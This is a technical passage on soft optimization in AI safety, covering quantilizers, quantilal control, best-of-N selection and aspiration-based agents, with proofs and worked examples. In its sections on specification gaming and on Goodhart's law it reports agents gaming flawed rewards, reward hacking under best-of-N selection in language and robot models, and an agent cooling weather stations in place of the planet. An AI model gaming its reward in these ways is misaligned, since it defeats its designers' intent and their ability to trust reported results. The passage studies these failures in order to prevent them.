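The definitions so far depend only on a policy's returns. A quantilizer also takes into account how ordinary an option is, by drawing at random from the top fraction $q$ of a base distribution. Jessica Taylor of MIRI proposed it in *Quantilizers* (2016). The designer supplies the base distribution $\gamma$, for example by estimating how likely a person is to choose each option. MIRI's announcement of Taylor's work, *New paper*, describes the result as a compromise between a human and an expected utility maximizer.

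To find the probabilities, the agent ranks the options by expected utility and adds up their base probabilities, starting with the best option, until the sum reaches $q$. If the last option would push the sum past $q$, the agent counts only the part of its probability needed to reach $q$. It then divides each counted probability by $q$ so that they add up to 1.

Suppose the program that has to obtain paperclips uses a base distribution that reflects what office workers do:

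| Plan | Expected paperclips | Base probability | $q=0.5$ | $q=0.1$ | $q=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert a factory's deliveries | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Order a box | 100 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Bend wire by hand | 10 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask a colleague | 7 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With $q=0.1$, the program orders a box nine times out of ten. Listing 98 ways to divert the deliveries would not change this, because their total base probability would still be 0.01.

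With $q=0.5$, the program draws from exactly the plans that meet the earlier threshold of 10 paperclips. Any agent that chooses among acceptable options in proportion to their probability under the base distribution $\gamma$ is a quantilizer, and its $q$ is the share of $\gamma$ that meets the threshold. If the designer fixes $q$ instead of the threshold, the threshold depends on $\gamma$.

At $q=1$, a quantilizer samples from the base distribution $\gamma$. As $q$ approaches 0, it becomes a maximizer over the options with nonzero probability under $\gamma$. The program becomes such a maximizer at $q=0.01$, the base probability of its best plan. A quantilizer never takes an option with a base probability of 0, however small $q$ is.

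### The guarantee

The construction never makes an option more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer takes option $a$, and let $C(a)\ge 0$ be a cost that the utility function leaves out. Then

$$E_Q[C]=\sum_a Q(a)\,C(a)\;\le\;\sum_a\frac{\gamma(a)}{q}\,C(a)=\frac{E_\gamma[C]}{q}.$$

The expected cost is thus at most 10 times that of the base distribution for $q=0.1$ and 100 times for $q=0.01$. This bound holds even if the agent does not know the cost. If diverting the deliveries causes a million dollars in damage, the expected damage is 10,000 dollars under the base distribution and 100,000 dollars for the program with $q=0.1$.

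Taylor also proved that no other rule achieves a higher expected utility with the same protection. If a rule takes some option $a$ with a probability above $\gamma(a)/q$, a hidden cost of $k/\gamma(a)$ on that option alone gives an expected cost of $k$ under the base distribution but more than $k/q$ under the rule. A rule that guarantees an expected cost of at most $k/q$ whenever the expected cost under the base distribution is at most $k$ must therefore keep the probability of each option within $\gamma(a)/q$. The quantilizer maximizes expected utility within these limits because it gives the options with the highest utility as much probability as allowed before moving to the next best.

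The guarantee requires that the cost is never negative, so the stated utility must not underestimate any option. Suppose the top tenth of options each have a hidden cost of 9 and all the others have a hidden cost of −1. The average hidden cost is 0 under the base distribution, but a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ always incurs a cost of 9.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, examined which strategy gives the best guarantee under different assumptions. He assumes that the average hidden cost of human demonstrations is at most $k$. The reasoning, as his post *When to use quantilization* explains, is that teachers may forget to mention some possible failures, but not the mistakes they often make themselves. If no option has a hidden benefit greater than $c$, the quantilizer's expected hidden cost is at most

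$$\frac{k}{q}+\frac{1-q}{q}\,c,$$

which is 9 in the example. If hidden benefits have no limit but hidden costs do, either pure optimization or pure imitation gives the best guarantee. If neither has a limit, only imitation has any guarantee at all.

### Whole policies and single steps

In an MDP, an option can be a whole policy or a single action. The first approach uses a base distribution over policies and ranks them by $V^\pi(s_0)$. The agent draws one policy at the start and follows it to the end. Any sequence of events $h$ then has the probability

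$$P_Q(h)=\sum_\pi Q(\pi)P_\pi(h)\;\le\;\frac1q\sum_\pi\gamma(\pi)P_\pi(h)=\frac{P_\gamma(h)}{q},$$

so the guarantee holds for an episode of any length, even if the cost depends on everything that happens in it.

In the game show, suppose the base distribution gives equal probability to the two pure policies, always taking and always passing. With $q=1$, the contestant draws either policy with probability 1/2 and has an expected return of 8.75. With $q=1/2$, only passing is in the top half, so the contestant always passes and gets the maximum expected return of 9. With $q=3/4$, the contestant passes with probability $\tfrac12\div\tfrac34=\tfrac23$. Drawing again after a win gives the same probabilities, because the contestant has only one decision to make.

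The second approach draws a new action at every step from the top fraction $q$ of the actions a base policy might take. Each draw can make an action up to $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the base policy, so a sequence of $T$ actions can become up to $1/q^T$ times as likely. With $q=0.1$ and five steps, this factor is 100,000.

This limit is attainable. Suppose a machine needs a safety check at the start of each hour of a five-hour shift. Skipping a check speeds up production, and the machine breaks only if the operator skips all five. A human operator skips each check with probability 0.1, independently of the others, and so breaks the machine once in 100,000 shifts. An agent that draws a whole policy with $q=0.1$ breaks it once in 10,000 shifts. An agent that draws from the most productive tenth of actions every hour skips every check and breaks the machine on every shift, although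 none of its actions is unusual on its own.

A designer can restore the overall limit of $1/q$ by using the fraction $q^{1/T}$ at each step. For the machine, this is $0.1^{1/5}\approx0.63$. With 100 steps, it would be about 0.98, which is almost pure imitation of the base distribution.

Drawing a whole policy has the opposite weakness in long episodes, where it may improve little on the base distribution. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that ordinary quantilizers do poorly in repeated games. Suppose a person who follows the base distribution earns 0 or 1 with equal probability in each of 100 rounds. The best tenth of all sequences earns about 59 on average, compared with 50 for the base distribution. An agent that draws from the better half of actions in every round earns 100. If the total harm is the sum of the harm from each round, and no round affects another, this agent's expected harm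 is at most twice that of the base distribution. Drawing at every step therefore works better for independent decisions, but it gives little protection when harm comes from a combination of decisions.

### Drawing again after replanning

An agent that draws a whole policy can end up drawing at every step if it replans. Suppose an agent takes two steps that each yield 0 or 1, and the base distribution gives the four possible sequences equal probability. With $q=3/4$, the agent rules out the sequence of two zeros and draws each of the other three with probability 1/3. It starts with a 1 two thirds of the time. After a first 1, the second step is equally likely to yield 0 or 1.

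If the agent instead draws again after the first step, from the best three quarters of the possible continuations, it picks 1 with probability 2/3. The probability of two ones rises from 1/3 to $\tfrac23\times\tfrac23=\tfrac49$. This is 16/9 times the base probability of 1/4, while a single draw allows at most 4/3 times. The agent may also produce two zeros, which its first draw had ruled out. In general, $m$ draws in one episode can raise a sequence's probability to as much as $1/q^m$ times its base probability, so the single-draw limit of $1/q$ no longer holds for an agent that replans at every step.

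The agent passes the replanning test if it keeps the policy it drew. It also passes if it redraws from the original top fraction, giving more weight to policies that were more likely to produce what has happened so far. In the example, after a first step of 1, it would choose 0 or 1 with equal probability, as before.

Kolb's research proposal *Scalable Soft Optimization* describes a way to spread a single draw over many steps. At each step, the agent weights every action by its base probability times the chance that the whole episode will end up in the top fraction if the base policy continues from there. In the two-step example, a first action of 1 always leads to an acceptable sequence and a first action of 0 does so half the time, so the agent picks 1 with probability 2/3. After a 0, it must pick 1. Each acceptable sequence again has probability 1/3. As with a target return, the agent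 has to remember the rewards it has received.

Ranking episodes instead of policies works only if actions have deterministic results. Otherwise, it rewards good luck. Suppose a safe action returns 5, while a risky one returns 10 with probability 0.1 and otherwise loses 100. If the base policy takes each half the time, the best 5 percent of episodes are those where the risky action returned 10. An agent that imitates these episodes takes the risky action and loses 100 nine times out of ten. A quantilizer that ranks policies by expected return avoids this mistake, but Kolb considers it infeasible to break that version down into individual action choices.

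### Quantilal control

A list of policies is also impractical because the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Kosoy (2018), in *Computing an exact quantilal policy*, gives an efficient algorithm for a related definition, quantilal control, which starts from a single reference policy $\sigma$. The known reward $R(s)$ depends on the state and omits a penalty $P(s)\ge0$. The agent doesn't know the penalty, only that its average under $\sigma$ is at most 1. It looks for the policy with the best guaranteed result:

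$$\max_\pi\;\min_{P\ge0,\;E_\sigma[P]\le1}\;E_\pi[R-\eta P].$$

The number $\eta$ sets the penalty's weight. The averages run over the whole course of events, and geometric discounting gives step $n$ the weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^n$, where $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1.

Let $Z_\pi(s)$ be the weighted share of time that the agent spends in state $s$. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state that the agent visits most disproportionately compared with the reference policy. The guaranteed result is therefore

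$$\sum_s Z_\pi(s)R(s)\;-\;\eta\,\max_s\frac{Z_\pi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}.$$

The largest ratio corresponds to $1/q$. But an ordinary quantilizer can shift probability freely between options, whereas here the transition probabilities limit how the agent can spend its time. The best policy is therefore not always a draw from a top fraction.

This formula depends on the policy only through the shares of time, so two policies with the same shares are equally good. This means we can use a simple policy. If a policy uses the whole history, we can replace its choice in state $s$ at step $n$ with the average of its choices in that situation. The new policy visits every state with the same probability at every step as the original, but it is Markov, which here means that it depends only on the current state and the step number.

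With geometric discounting, the agent can ignore the step number too. If $\zeta_0(s')$ is the probability of starting in state $s'$, the shares satisfy

$$Z(s')=(1-\lambda)\,\zeta_0(s')+\lambda\sum_{s,a}Z(s)\,\pi(a\mid s)\,T(s'\mid s,a).$$

This equation still holds if we replace the policy's choices in each state with their average over all steps, using the appropriate weights. The averaged policy is stationary, meaning that it depends only on the state, and the equation has only one solution for such a policy. The averaged policy therefore visits each state, and takes each action there, as often as the original policy did.

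Kosoy's algorithm looks for the shares $\phi(s,a)$ of time in which the agent is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Writing $\phi(s)$ for the sum over actions, it maximizes a number $v$ subject to

$$v\;\le\;\sum_t R(t)\,\phi(t)-\eta\,\frac{\phi(s)}{Z_\sigma(s)}\qquad\text{for every state } s \text{ that } \sigma \text{ visits}.$$

The shares must also satisfy the equation for $Z$, and $\phi(s)$ must be 0 in states that $\sigma$ never visits, because the penalty there could be arbitrarily large. All these conditions are linear, so the problem is a linear program, solvable in polynomial time. The policy then takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $\phi(s,a)/\phi(s)$. Unlike an ordinary optimal policy, it may have to randomize.

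Recomputing the policy at a later state can still change the plan. In the game show, suppose that the reference contestant passes after half of all wins and that only the final outcome counts. Always passing after a win raises the expected return from 8.75 to 9. But because the reference contestant passes in only a quarter of all games, passing could have a hidden penalty of 4. The expected penalty is then 2 for a contestant who always passes after a win and 1 for one who copies the reference contestant. Always passing is better only if $\eta$ is below 0.25.

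If the contestant recomputes after a win, passing raises the expected return from 9.5 to 10. The reference contestant now passes half the time, so a limit of 1 on the average penalty allows a penalty of only 2 for passing. The expected penalty is again 2 for always passing and 1 for copying the reference contestant, so always passing is better if $\eta$ is below 0.5. With $\eta=0.4$, a contestant who planned to copy the reference contestant would abandon the plan after winning. To remain consistent, the contestant has to raise the limit on the average penalty to 2 after a win, since the entire penalty may fall on cases where the toss is won.

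### Tests against specification gaming

Specification gaming means scoring highly on the reward the designer wrote down while doing badly at what the designer wanted. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied a simple case in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, using a grid of 25 tiles. One tile showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, while one, two or four goal tiles showed their true reward of 0.9. Empty tiles gave 0.1. Over 100 runs of a million steps each, Q-learning agents could not overcome the false reward. An agent that chose at random among tiles with a high observed reward did better. If it stays on the tile it picks, its average true reward is 0.45 with one goal tile, when it has a 1 in 2 chance of picking a goal, and 0.72 with four, when the chance is 4 in 5.

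Carey tested the idea on three harder tasks with human demonstrations:

| Task | Reward given to the agent | What the designer wanted | Demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Position to the right | Reach the finish quickly | 901 |
| Hopper | Forward lean | Keep moving forward without falling | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Score without trapping the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

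For each task, he ranked the human episodes by the flawed reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction $q$. He compared this network with one that imitated all the episodes and with a reinforcement learning agent that maximized the flawed reward.

The reinforcement learning agents gamed the reward in all three tasks. The car stayed on the right-hand hill, the hopper leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball player kept the ball bouncing between the bumpers. The quantilizers did better than these agents by the designer's standard in every task, but a quantilizer clearly beat plain imitation only in Hopper, with $q=0.01$. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation.

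These results do not follow the theory closely. The guarantee applied only in Video Pinball, because the hidden part of the reward there could only be a penalty, yet quantilization worked best in Hopper. The top 1 percent contains about 38 episodes in Hopper, nine in Mountain Car and four in Video Pinball, which is very little to learn from. Carey also points out that the networks only approximate the distribution they should sample from. In Hopper they used the average of the predicted movements instead of sampling, and that average may be a movement no person would make. The experiments therefore show the benefit of staying close to human behavior more clearly than the benefit of selecting its best part.

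LessWrong's *Quantilization* page calls the quantilizer more of a theoretical tool than a practical design, but a close relative, best-of-$N$, is easy to build. A comment on *Explained simply: Quantilizers* recommends this method, which draws $N$ options from the base distribution $\gamma$ and takes the best. An option $a$ can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ draws, so its probability of being chosen is at most $N\gamma(a)$, the same limit as for a quantilizer with $q=1/N$. Best-of-$N$ choices are slightly worse by the stated utility, ranking at the 91st percentile on average for $N=10$, compared with the 95th for the quantilizer.

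Researchers have since tested this method extensively on language models, using a learned reward model as the stated utility. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf et al., 2025) proves that, under its assumptions, the expected true reward has at most one peak as $N$ grows. In the paper's experiments, the true reward rose and then collapsed, while the reward model's score kept rising. The paper proposes finding the peak in advance from a sample of true rewards.

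The best $N$ for one task may be wrong for another. *Whether or Where?* (2026) examined 13 learned reward models and found that the outcome depends on both the reward model and the base distribution. On one set of programming problems, with the same reward model, performance fell by 0.011 between the best $N$ and $N=32$ when the answers came from one language model, and by 0.178 when they came from another. If answers with undeservedly high scores make up 1 percent of the base distribution and outrank all the others, they account for a tenth of what a quantilizer picks at $q=0.1$ and everything it picks at $q=0.01$. *Embedded Agency* (2019) warned that lowering $q$ may seem to improve performance until the agent suddenly fails.

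Two other remedies change how an answer is selected. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) lowers the scores of answers unlike the base model's typical ones, because the reward model is least reliable there. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) spreads the choice over several high-scoring candidates in tests with models that control robots. With 75 candidates, some settings raised the share of tasks completed safely by 8 to 9 percentage points from 43.8 percent. Spreading the choice too widely lost most of this gain.

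### The few-bits objection

One critic argues that a quantilizer achieves little more than an optimizer limited to a few bits of output. Suppose $q=2^{-n}$, and fix a list of options drawn at random from the base distribution. About one in $2^n$ of them belongs to the top fraction $q$, so a list a few times $2^n$ entries long will almost certainly contain one. Its position takes slightly more than $n$ bits to write down. An optimizer limited to outputting a position in the list can therefore do about as well as the quantilizer. For $q=0.1$, $n$ is about 3.3, and for $q=10^{-6}$, it is about 20.

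The comparison also works in reverse if the base distribution consists of random strategies written in a rich enough language. A strategy that takes $n$ bits to specify then has probability at least $2^{-n}$, up to a constant factor. A quantilizer with $q$ slightly below that probability will do at least as well as the best strategy of that length. The critic concludes that quantilization amounts to confining an AI by limiting its output, an approach that MIRI had already found unsatisfactory.

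A quantilizer's usefulness and safety depend heavily on its base distribution. If the distribution consists of random movements, a robot needs an extremely small $q$ to do anything useful, and the remaining options may well include a short program for something dangerous. If it consists of people steering the robot by remote control, a few bits of selection can achieve more. Suppose those people manage to make coffee half the time. A quantilizer with $q=0.25$ always succeeds, using two bits to select among things that people would do. The equivalence then supports using a quantilizer, because an optimizer that can only choose among $N$ draws from a trusted distribution has the same $N$-fold limit on expected cost. The quantilizer and the optimizer may still differ internally. A powerful optimizer might find a way to affect the world other than through its permitted output, while a program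 that only samples and ranks does not search for one.

The objection is harder to answer when it concerns usefulness, because the limit of $1/q$ applies to successes as well as costs. If people would solve a problem once in a million attempts, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ solves it at most once in 10,000. To solve it reliably, the quantilizer needs a $q$ of about one in a million, and the guarantee then allows a millionfold increase in expected cost. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, reaches a similar conclusion about quantilizers that sample from a model of human behavior. Each additional bit of selection doubles the number of samples needed and makes unusual and possibly dangerous outputs more likely. He doubts that this can compete with training a larger model.

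A reply to Jermyn's post argues that quantilizers are supposed to be safer than maximizers, not safer than the model they sample from. They suit tasks that people can already do with some luck. The reply suggests that training another model on the selected outputs could reduce the computation needed for sampling. It considers the loss of safety from selection less important than the possibility that the base distribution was already unsafe.

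## Keeping the expected return inside an interval

A quantilizer avoids extreme behavior by staying close to a base distribution. A designer who has no trustworthy base distribution can instead limit the expected return from above as well as from below, so that a policy can also fail by achieving too much. The strictest version requires the expected return to equal a single value $E$, called a point aspiration:

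$$V^\pi(s_0)=E.$$

An attainable threshold always accepts the maximizing policy. A point aspiration rejects it unless $E$ is the feasible maximum.

*Aspiration-based, non-maximizing AI agent designs* (Heitzig, 2024) collects the SatisfIA project's posts on agents of this kind. One of the project's examples is a climate-managing AI that has to keep global warming between zero and two degrees without reducing global GDP. The project contrasts aspirations like this with satisficing, which it takes to mean pursuing an objective where more is better but stopping early. An aspiration is also a satisficing standard in the broader sense of accepting whatever is good enough.

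A commenter on *Satisficers want to become maximisers* suggested a utility function that penalizes anything above the target. But the agent would still be a maximizer and, like one with a capped utility, would keep recounting its paperclips. A point aspiration avoids this because it applies only to the expectation.

### The algorithm for a single value

Before the episode starts, the agent computes the feasibility interval of every state, from $V^{\min}(s)$ to $V^{\max}(s)$. It does the same for every action. The interval from $Q^{\min}(s,a)$ to $Q^{\max}(s,a)$ contains the expected returns that are still possible if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. In each state, the agent then has a current aspiration $e(s)$, which is $E$ at the start, and proceeds as follows:

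1. Give every action an aspiration $e(s,a)$, the value in the action's interval closest to $e(s)$. This is called clipping.
2. Pick an under-achieving action $a^-$ with $e(s,a^-)\le e(s)$ and an over-achieving action $a^+$ with $e(s,a^+)\ge e(s)$.
3. Take $a^+$ with probability $p$ and $a^-$ otherwise, where

$$p=\frac{e(s)-e(s,a^-)}{e(s,a^+)-e(s,a^-)}.$$

If the two aspirations are equal, any probability will do.

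4. After taking action $a$, compute the relative position of its aspiration in its interval:

$$\lambda=\frac{e(s,a)-Q^{\min}(s,a)}{Q^{\max}(s,a)-Q^{\min}(s,a)}.$$

5. Observe the next state $s'$ and place the new aspiration at the same relative position:

$$e(s')=V^{\min}(s')+\lambda\,\bigl[V^{\max}(s')-V^{\min}(s')\bigr].$$

If an action's interval is a single point, $\lambda$ can take any value between 0 and 1.

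Suitable actions always exist. The action that attains $V^{\min}(s)$ has an interval that begins at or below $e(s)$, so clipping cannot raise its aspiration above $e(s)$. The action that attains $V^{\max}(s)$ can serve as the over-achieving action because its interval ends at or above $e(s)$. Many other actions usually qualify too, and the selection rule determines which pair the agent uses.

### Apples and the game show

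The household robot that aims for 2.5 apples on average can walk to the market, take public transport or stay home. Walking always gets it there in time, while public transport does so with probability 2/3. At the market it buys three apples or six.

| Action | Feasibility interval | Aspiration after clipping |
|---|---|---|
| Walk | 3 to 6 | 3 |
| Take public transport | 2 to 4 | 2.5 |
| Stay home | 0 | 0 |

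Suppose the robot picks staying home as the under-achieving action and walking as the over-achieving one. It then walks with probability $(2.5-0)/(3-0)=5/6$. The aspiration of 3 lies at the lower end of the interval for walking, so $\lambda=0$ and the robot buys three apples at the market. On average it brings home $5/6\times3=2.5$ apples.

If the robot pairs staying home with public transport instead, it takes public transport with probability 1, because that action's aspiration is already 2.5. This aspiration lies a quarter of the way from 2 to 4, so the robot aims for 3.75 at the market, a quarter of the way from 3 to 6. It gets this average by buying six apples a quarter of the time and three otherwise.

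An aspiration of 3.5 lies within the intervals for both walking and public transport, so the robot may toss a coin between them. If it walked, it then aims for 3.5 apples at the market. If it took public transport, it aims for 5.25 to make up for the times it arrives too late.

In the game show, an aspiration of 8.75 lies halfway between the feasible limits of 8.5 and 9. After a win, the aspiration therefore moves halfway between 9 and 10, to 9.5, and the contestant passes with probability 1/2. The expected return at the start is

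$$\tfrac12\cdot8+\tfrac12\cdot9.5=8.75.$$

### Why the average comes out right

The proof works backwards from the terminal states, where the only feasible value is 0 and the aspiration is therefore 0 as well. Suppose the agent meets its aspiration in every state that may follow the current one. If it takes action $a$, its expected return is

$$\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[r(s,a,s')+e(s')\bigr]=(1-\lambda)\,Q^{\min}(s,a)+\lambda\,Q^{\max}(s,a)=e(s,a).$$

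The first equality holds because $\lambda$ is the same for every next state, so averaging the lower ends of their intervals gives $Q^{\min}$ and averaging the upper ends gives $Q^{\max}$. This equality is the averaging condition that distinguishes a planned change of aspiration from drift. The probability $p$ then makes the two actions' aspirations average to $e(s)$, so the agent meets its aspiration in the current state too. Since $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1, every aspiration stays within its state's feasibility interval.

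Using the same $\lambda$ everywhere also limits how much the agent's standards can vary with chance. If only the expected return had to meet a threshold, an agent could let its standard fall to −90 after a rare event and compensate by aiming higher after other outcomes. With the same $\lambda$, an agent that aims for the middle of the feasible range before a chance event aims for the middle of the new feasible range after it, whatever the outcome.

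### From a single value to an interval

A point aspiration can leave an agent very little choice. In the game show, the contestant gets an expected return of 8.75 only by passing with a probability of exactly 1/2. If any expected return from 8.6 to 8.8 is acceptable, the contestant may pass with any probability from 0.2 to 0.6. Richer problems have many policies with the same expected return, but each policy must still match a point aspiration exactly. An aspiration interval relaxes this requirement.

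The algorithm changes only slightly. For each action, the agent takes the interval closest to its current aspiration interval, among those that fit into the action's feasibility interval and are no wider than the current one. It uses the midpoints to pick the two actions and compute $p$. The guarantee depends on this width limit. With it, mixing the two actions' intervals gives an interval that has the same midpoint as the current one and is no wider, so it lies inside the current one.

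An agent can pass the interval on to the next state by rescaling each end separately. In the game show, 8.6 and 8.8 lie 20 and 60 percent of the way from 8.5 to 9, so the interval after a win runs from 9.2 to 9.6. Rescaling this way preserves all the contestant's freedom.

Dima and colleagues use a method that also works for several measures at once. They rescale only the midpoint, place a copy of the old interval around it, and shrink the copy if it doesn't fit. The midpoint of 8.7 becomes 9.4 after a win, and the copy runs from 9.3 to 9.5. The contestant must then pass with probability between 0.3 and 0.5. This restriction keeps the expected return at the start between 8.65 and 8.75, well inside the required range, but excludes some acceptable policies.

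A narrower interval can also give the agent more freedom in its current choice. Dima and colleagues let the agent choose one candidate from all its actions by any criterion, then add a counteracting action only as often as needed to keep the average acceptable. Suppose the robot may bring home between 2 and 3 apples on average, and its candidate action is to walk to the market. If it keeps a full-width interval for the market, from 3 to 4, it has to stay home at least a quarter of the time, because it might otherwise average more than 3. If it commits to exactly 3 apples, it can always walk, but it then has no choice left at the market. A designer can spread the freedom over the episode by shrinking the interval gradually.

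### When "at least" becomes "between"

An agent with a threshold $k$ also accepts an interval of expected returns, from $k$ up to the feasible maximum. Dima and colleagues remark that such an agent may start out as a satisficer and later avoid maximizing when a satisficer would allow it.

In the game show with a threshold of 8.8, for example, the initial interval runs from 8.8 to 9, and its midpoint of 8.9 becomes 9.8 after a win. An interval of the same width centered on 9.8 runs from 9.7 to 9.9, so the contestant must pass with a probability between 0.7 and 0.9. The threshold alone would have allowed any probability from 0.6 to 1. The maximizing policy is acceptable at the start but not after a win.

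This happens because the range of possible returns after a win, from 9 to 10, is wider than the range before the toss, from 8.5 to 9, while the aspiration interval keeps its width. If the agent rescaled both ends, the interval after a win would run from 9.6 to 10 and still include the maximum. The interval therefore excludes the maximum because of how the algorithm passes it on, not because the instruction "at least 8.8" requires it. A designer who wants to reliably exclude maximization should set an upper limit below the feasible maximum from the start.

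### Several measures at once

Many tasks involve more than one quantity. *Outlook*, a post in the SatisfIA series, mentions a shopper who cares about the number of apples and the money spent. Dima and colleagues handle such tasks with an aspiration set, a region in which the vector of expected totals must lie. For instance, the instruction to buy ten apples or oranges in total for at most one euro each becomes

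$$\{(o,a,c): o,a\ge0,\; c\le o+a=10\},$$

where $o$ and $a$ are the numbers of oranges and apples and $c$ is the cost. The set must be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its points. The designer builds all the trade-offs into the set, so the agent never has to combine the measures into a single score.

With $d$ measures, the set of feasible totals can have a complicated shape. The algorithm therefore works inside a simplex, which is a triangle for two measures and a tetrahedron for three. Its corners are the expected totals of $d+1$ reference policies. With one measure, the reference policies are the maximizing and minimizing policies, and the simplex is the feasibility interval.

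When the agent moves to a new state, it finds the point in the new simplex that corresponds to the center of its aspiration set. It puts a copy of the set there and shrinks the copy until it fits. The agent shifts and shrinks the set in the same way when it chooses an action. It needs up to $d+1$ counteracting actions because the average may now be off in several directions. It uses a linear program to give the freely chosen action as much probability as possible.

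Both steps keep the aspiration set nonempty and feasible, a property Dima and colleagues call an invariant. An agent with a correct model therefore never reaches a state in which it cannot continue. If the initial aspiration set overlaps the feasible set, some choice of reference policies provides a suitable starting point.

The preparation takes time proportional to the number of possible transitions. Each later decision takes time proportional to the number of actions, regardless of the number of states. The time needed to find the reference policies is the least certain, because Dima and colleagues could not prove how long their search takes. They ran 1,000 simulations for each number of measures $d$ from one to eight, in random environments with ten steps, and the average number of policies they had to try was always below $2d+1$.

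Aspiration sets can also limit the probability of an event, because that probability is the expected value of a measure that is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A designer can require a probability of at least 0.9 for a desired event and at most 0.01 for an undesired one, and the algorithm carries both requirements forward together.

### What consistency requires

The definition passes the replanning test if the agent remembers its current aspiration. Dima and colleagues include this memory in their definition of a policy. The remembered aspiration is feasible in each later state, so the agent can compute new actions from there and still meet it. The selection rule may now favor different actions, but the expected return at the start doesn't change.

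An agent that forgets its aspiration can fail to meet it. If a contestant wins the toss and applies the original 8.75 again, every return still possible is higher than that. If the contestant then clips the aspiration to the nearest feasible value, 9, and takes the smaller prize, the expected return at the start is only 8.5.

The guarantee also requires a correct model. If the probability that public transport reaches the market in time is actually 1/2, a robot that assumes 2/3 brings home $0.5\times3.75=1.875$ apples on average instead of 2.5.

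The algorithm does not correct for unexpected gains either. It never subtracts what the agent has received, because the difference between the action's interval and the next state's interval already accounts for the expected amount. If a neighbor gives the robot two apples on the way, a gift the model doesn't include, the robot still aims for 3.75 at the market.

Subtracting the actual gain would correct this, but it can make the aspiration infeasible. Suppose an agent aims for 10 and its first action brings 15 or 1 with equal probability. If it receives 15, it would have to lose 5 afterwards, which may be impossible. If it receives 1, it aims for another 9 and ends with 10. If it stays at 15 in the first case, its average is 12.5. To average 10, it would then have to end with 5 in the second case, but subtraction makes it aim for 10.

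### Where extreme behavior returns

An agent with a feasible aspiration may still have to maximize. If $E$ equals the feasible maximum, $\lambda$ is 1 at every step. An aspiration just below the maximum leaves the agent little more freedom, as with a high threshold. An aspiration near the feasible minimum turns the agent into a minimizer, which can be just as dangerous when the quantity is, for example, global temperature.

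Clipping can have the same effect when the aspiration is moderate. Suppose the robot aims for 6 apples and can visit a stall that sells 1 or 2, or a wholesaler that sells between 10 and 20. Neither interval contains 6, so clipping gives the stall an aspiration of 2 and the wholesaler an aspiration of 10. The robot chooses each with probability 1/2, then buys as many apples as it can at the stall or as few as it can at the wholesaler. In a longer episode, it would keep maximizing or minimizing until the end, because its aspiration would stay at the same end of the interval.

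One remedy is to replace the maximizing and minimizing policies with two more moderate reference policies. The agent then imitates one of these at the ends of its intervals, but it can guarantee only a narrower range of aspirations. Another remedy is to rescale the aspiration to each action's interval instead of clipping it, which makes the return more variable. Suppose the robot can buy zero apples or one on each of two days and aims for a total of one. It always ends up with one if it clips, but if it rescales, it buys an apple with probability 1/2 each day and ends up with zero or two half the time.

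A correct average also permits extreme outcomes. The simplest way to meet a point aspiration is to toss a weighted coin at the start and then follow either the maximizing or the minimizing policy throughout. A climate-managing agent that had to restore the pre-industrial average temperature could do this by randomizing between an ice age and a runaway greenhouse effect. The apple robot has at least three ways of averaging 2.5:

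| Method | No apples | Three apples | Six apples | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk or stay home | 1/6 | 5/6 | 0 | 1.25 |
| Take public transport | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/6 | 4.25 |
| Maximize or minimize throughout | 7/12 | 0 | 5/12 | 8.75 |

Narrowing the aspiration interval does not help, because all three averages are already exactly right. The designer has to restrict the outcomes themselves, for example by adding the probability of an extreme outcome as another measure and limiting it. If this outcome depends on the accumulated return, the state must include that return, as with a target.

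SatisfIA also presents aspirations as a response to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. An upper limit removes the incentive to push a flawed measure as high as possible. But depending on the selection rule, an agent may still bring the measure into the required range by a shortcut, such as cooling the weather stations instead of the planet.

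### Safety criteria as a selection rule

Heitzig's plan to choose among acceptable policies by safety criteria requires good criteria, and the project's early examples show how difficult these are to find. Suppose a robot has seven days to collect 14 apples and can harvest or eat up to six a day. A moderate robot would harvest two a day. One criterion prefers actions that leave the aspiration near the middle of the action's feasibility interval, and another prefers moderate amounts on the current day. Strictly following them gives these harvests:

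| Criterion | Harvest on days 1 to 7 |
|---|---|
| Aspiration near the middle of its interval | 6, 6, 2, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Moderate amount today | 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 6, 6 |
| Sum of both, each scaled from 0 to 1 | 0, 1, 1, 1, 2, 4, 5 |

The first two criteria lead to the extreme actions they were meant to prevent, at the beginning or at the end of the week. Using their sum avoids harvesting six apples on any day but still leaves most of the work until last. The result also depends on scaling: if the robot adds the unscaled squared distances from the two midpoints, it harvests 6, 4, 2 and 1 apples on the first four days. The underlying problem is that these criteria account for only one step ahead.

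The variance of the return raises a similar problem. A simple rule for keeping it low is to choose an action whose aspiration is close to the current one, but this can fail. When the apple robot's aspiration is 2.5, the rule favors public transport, whose aspiration is also 2.5, even though the variance is 4.25 instead of 1.25. The rule doesn't account for the risk of arriving late. Dima and colleagues give a recursive formula for the actual variance, which requires computing how the agent will behave in later states.

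They also propose criteria that look further ahead. The disordering potential measures how unpredictable the agent could make the future if it tried, or if it malfunctioned. It is the highest possible entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, of the sequence of later events:

$$H(s)=\log\sum_a e^{H(s,a)},\qquad H(s,a)=\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\bigl[-\log T(s'\mid s,a)+H(s')\bigr].$$

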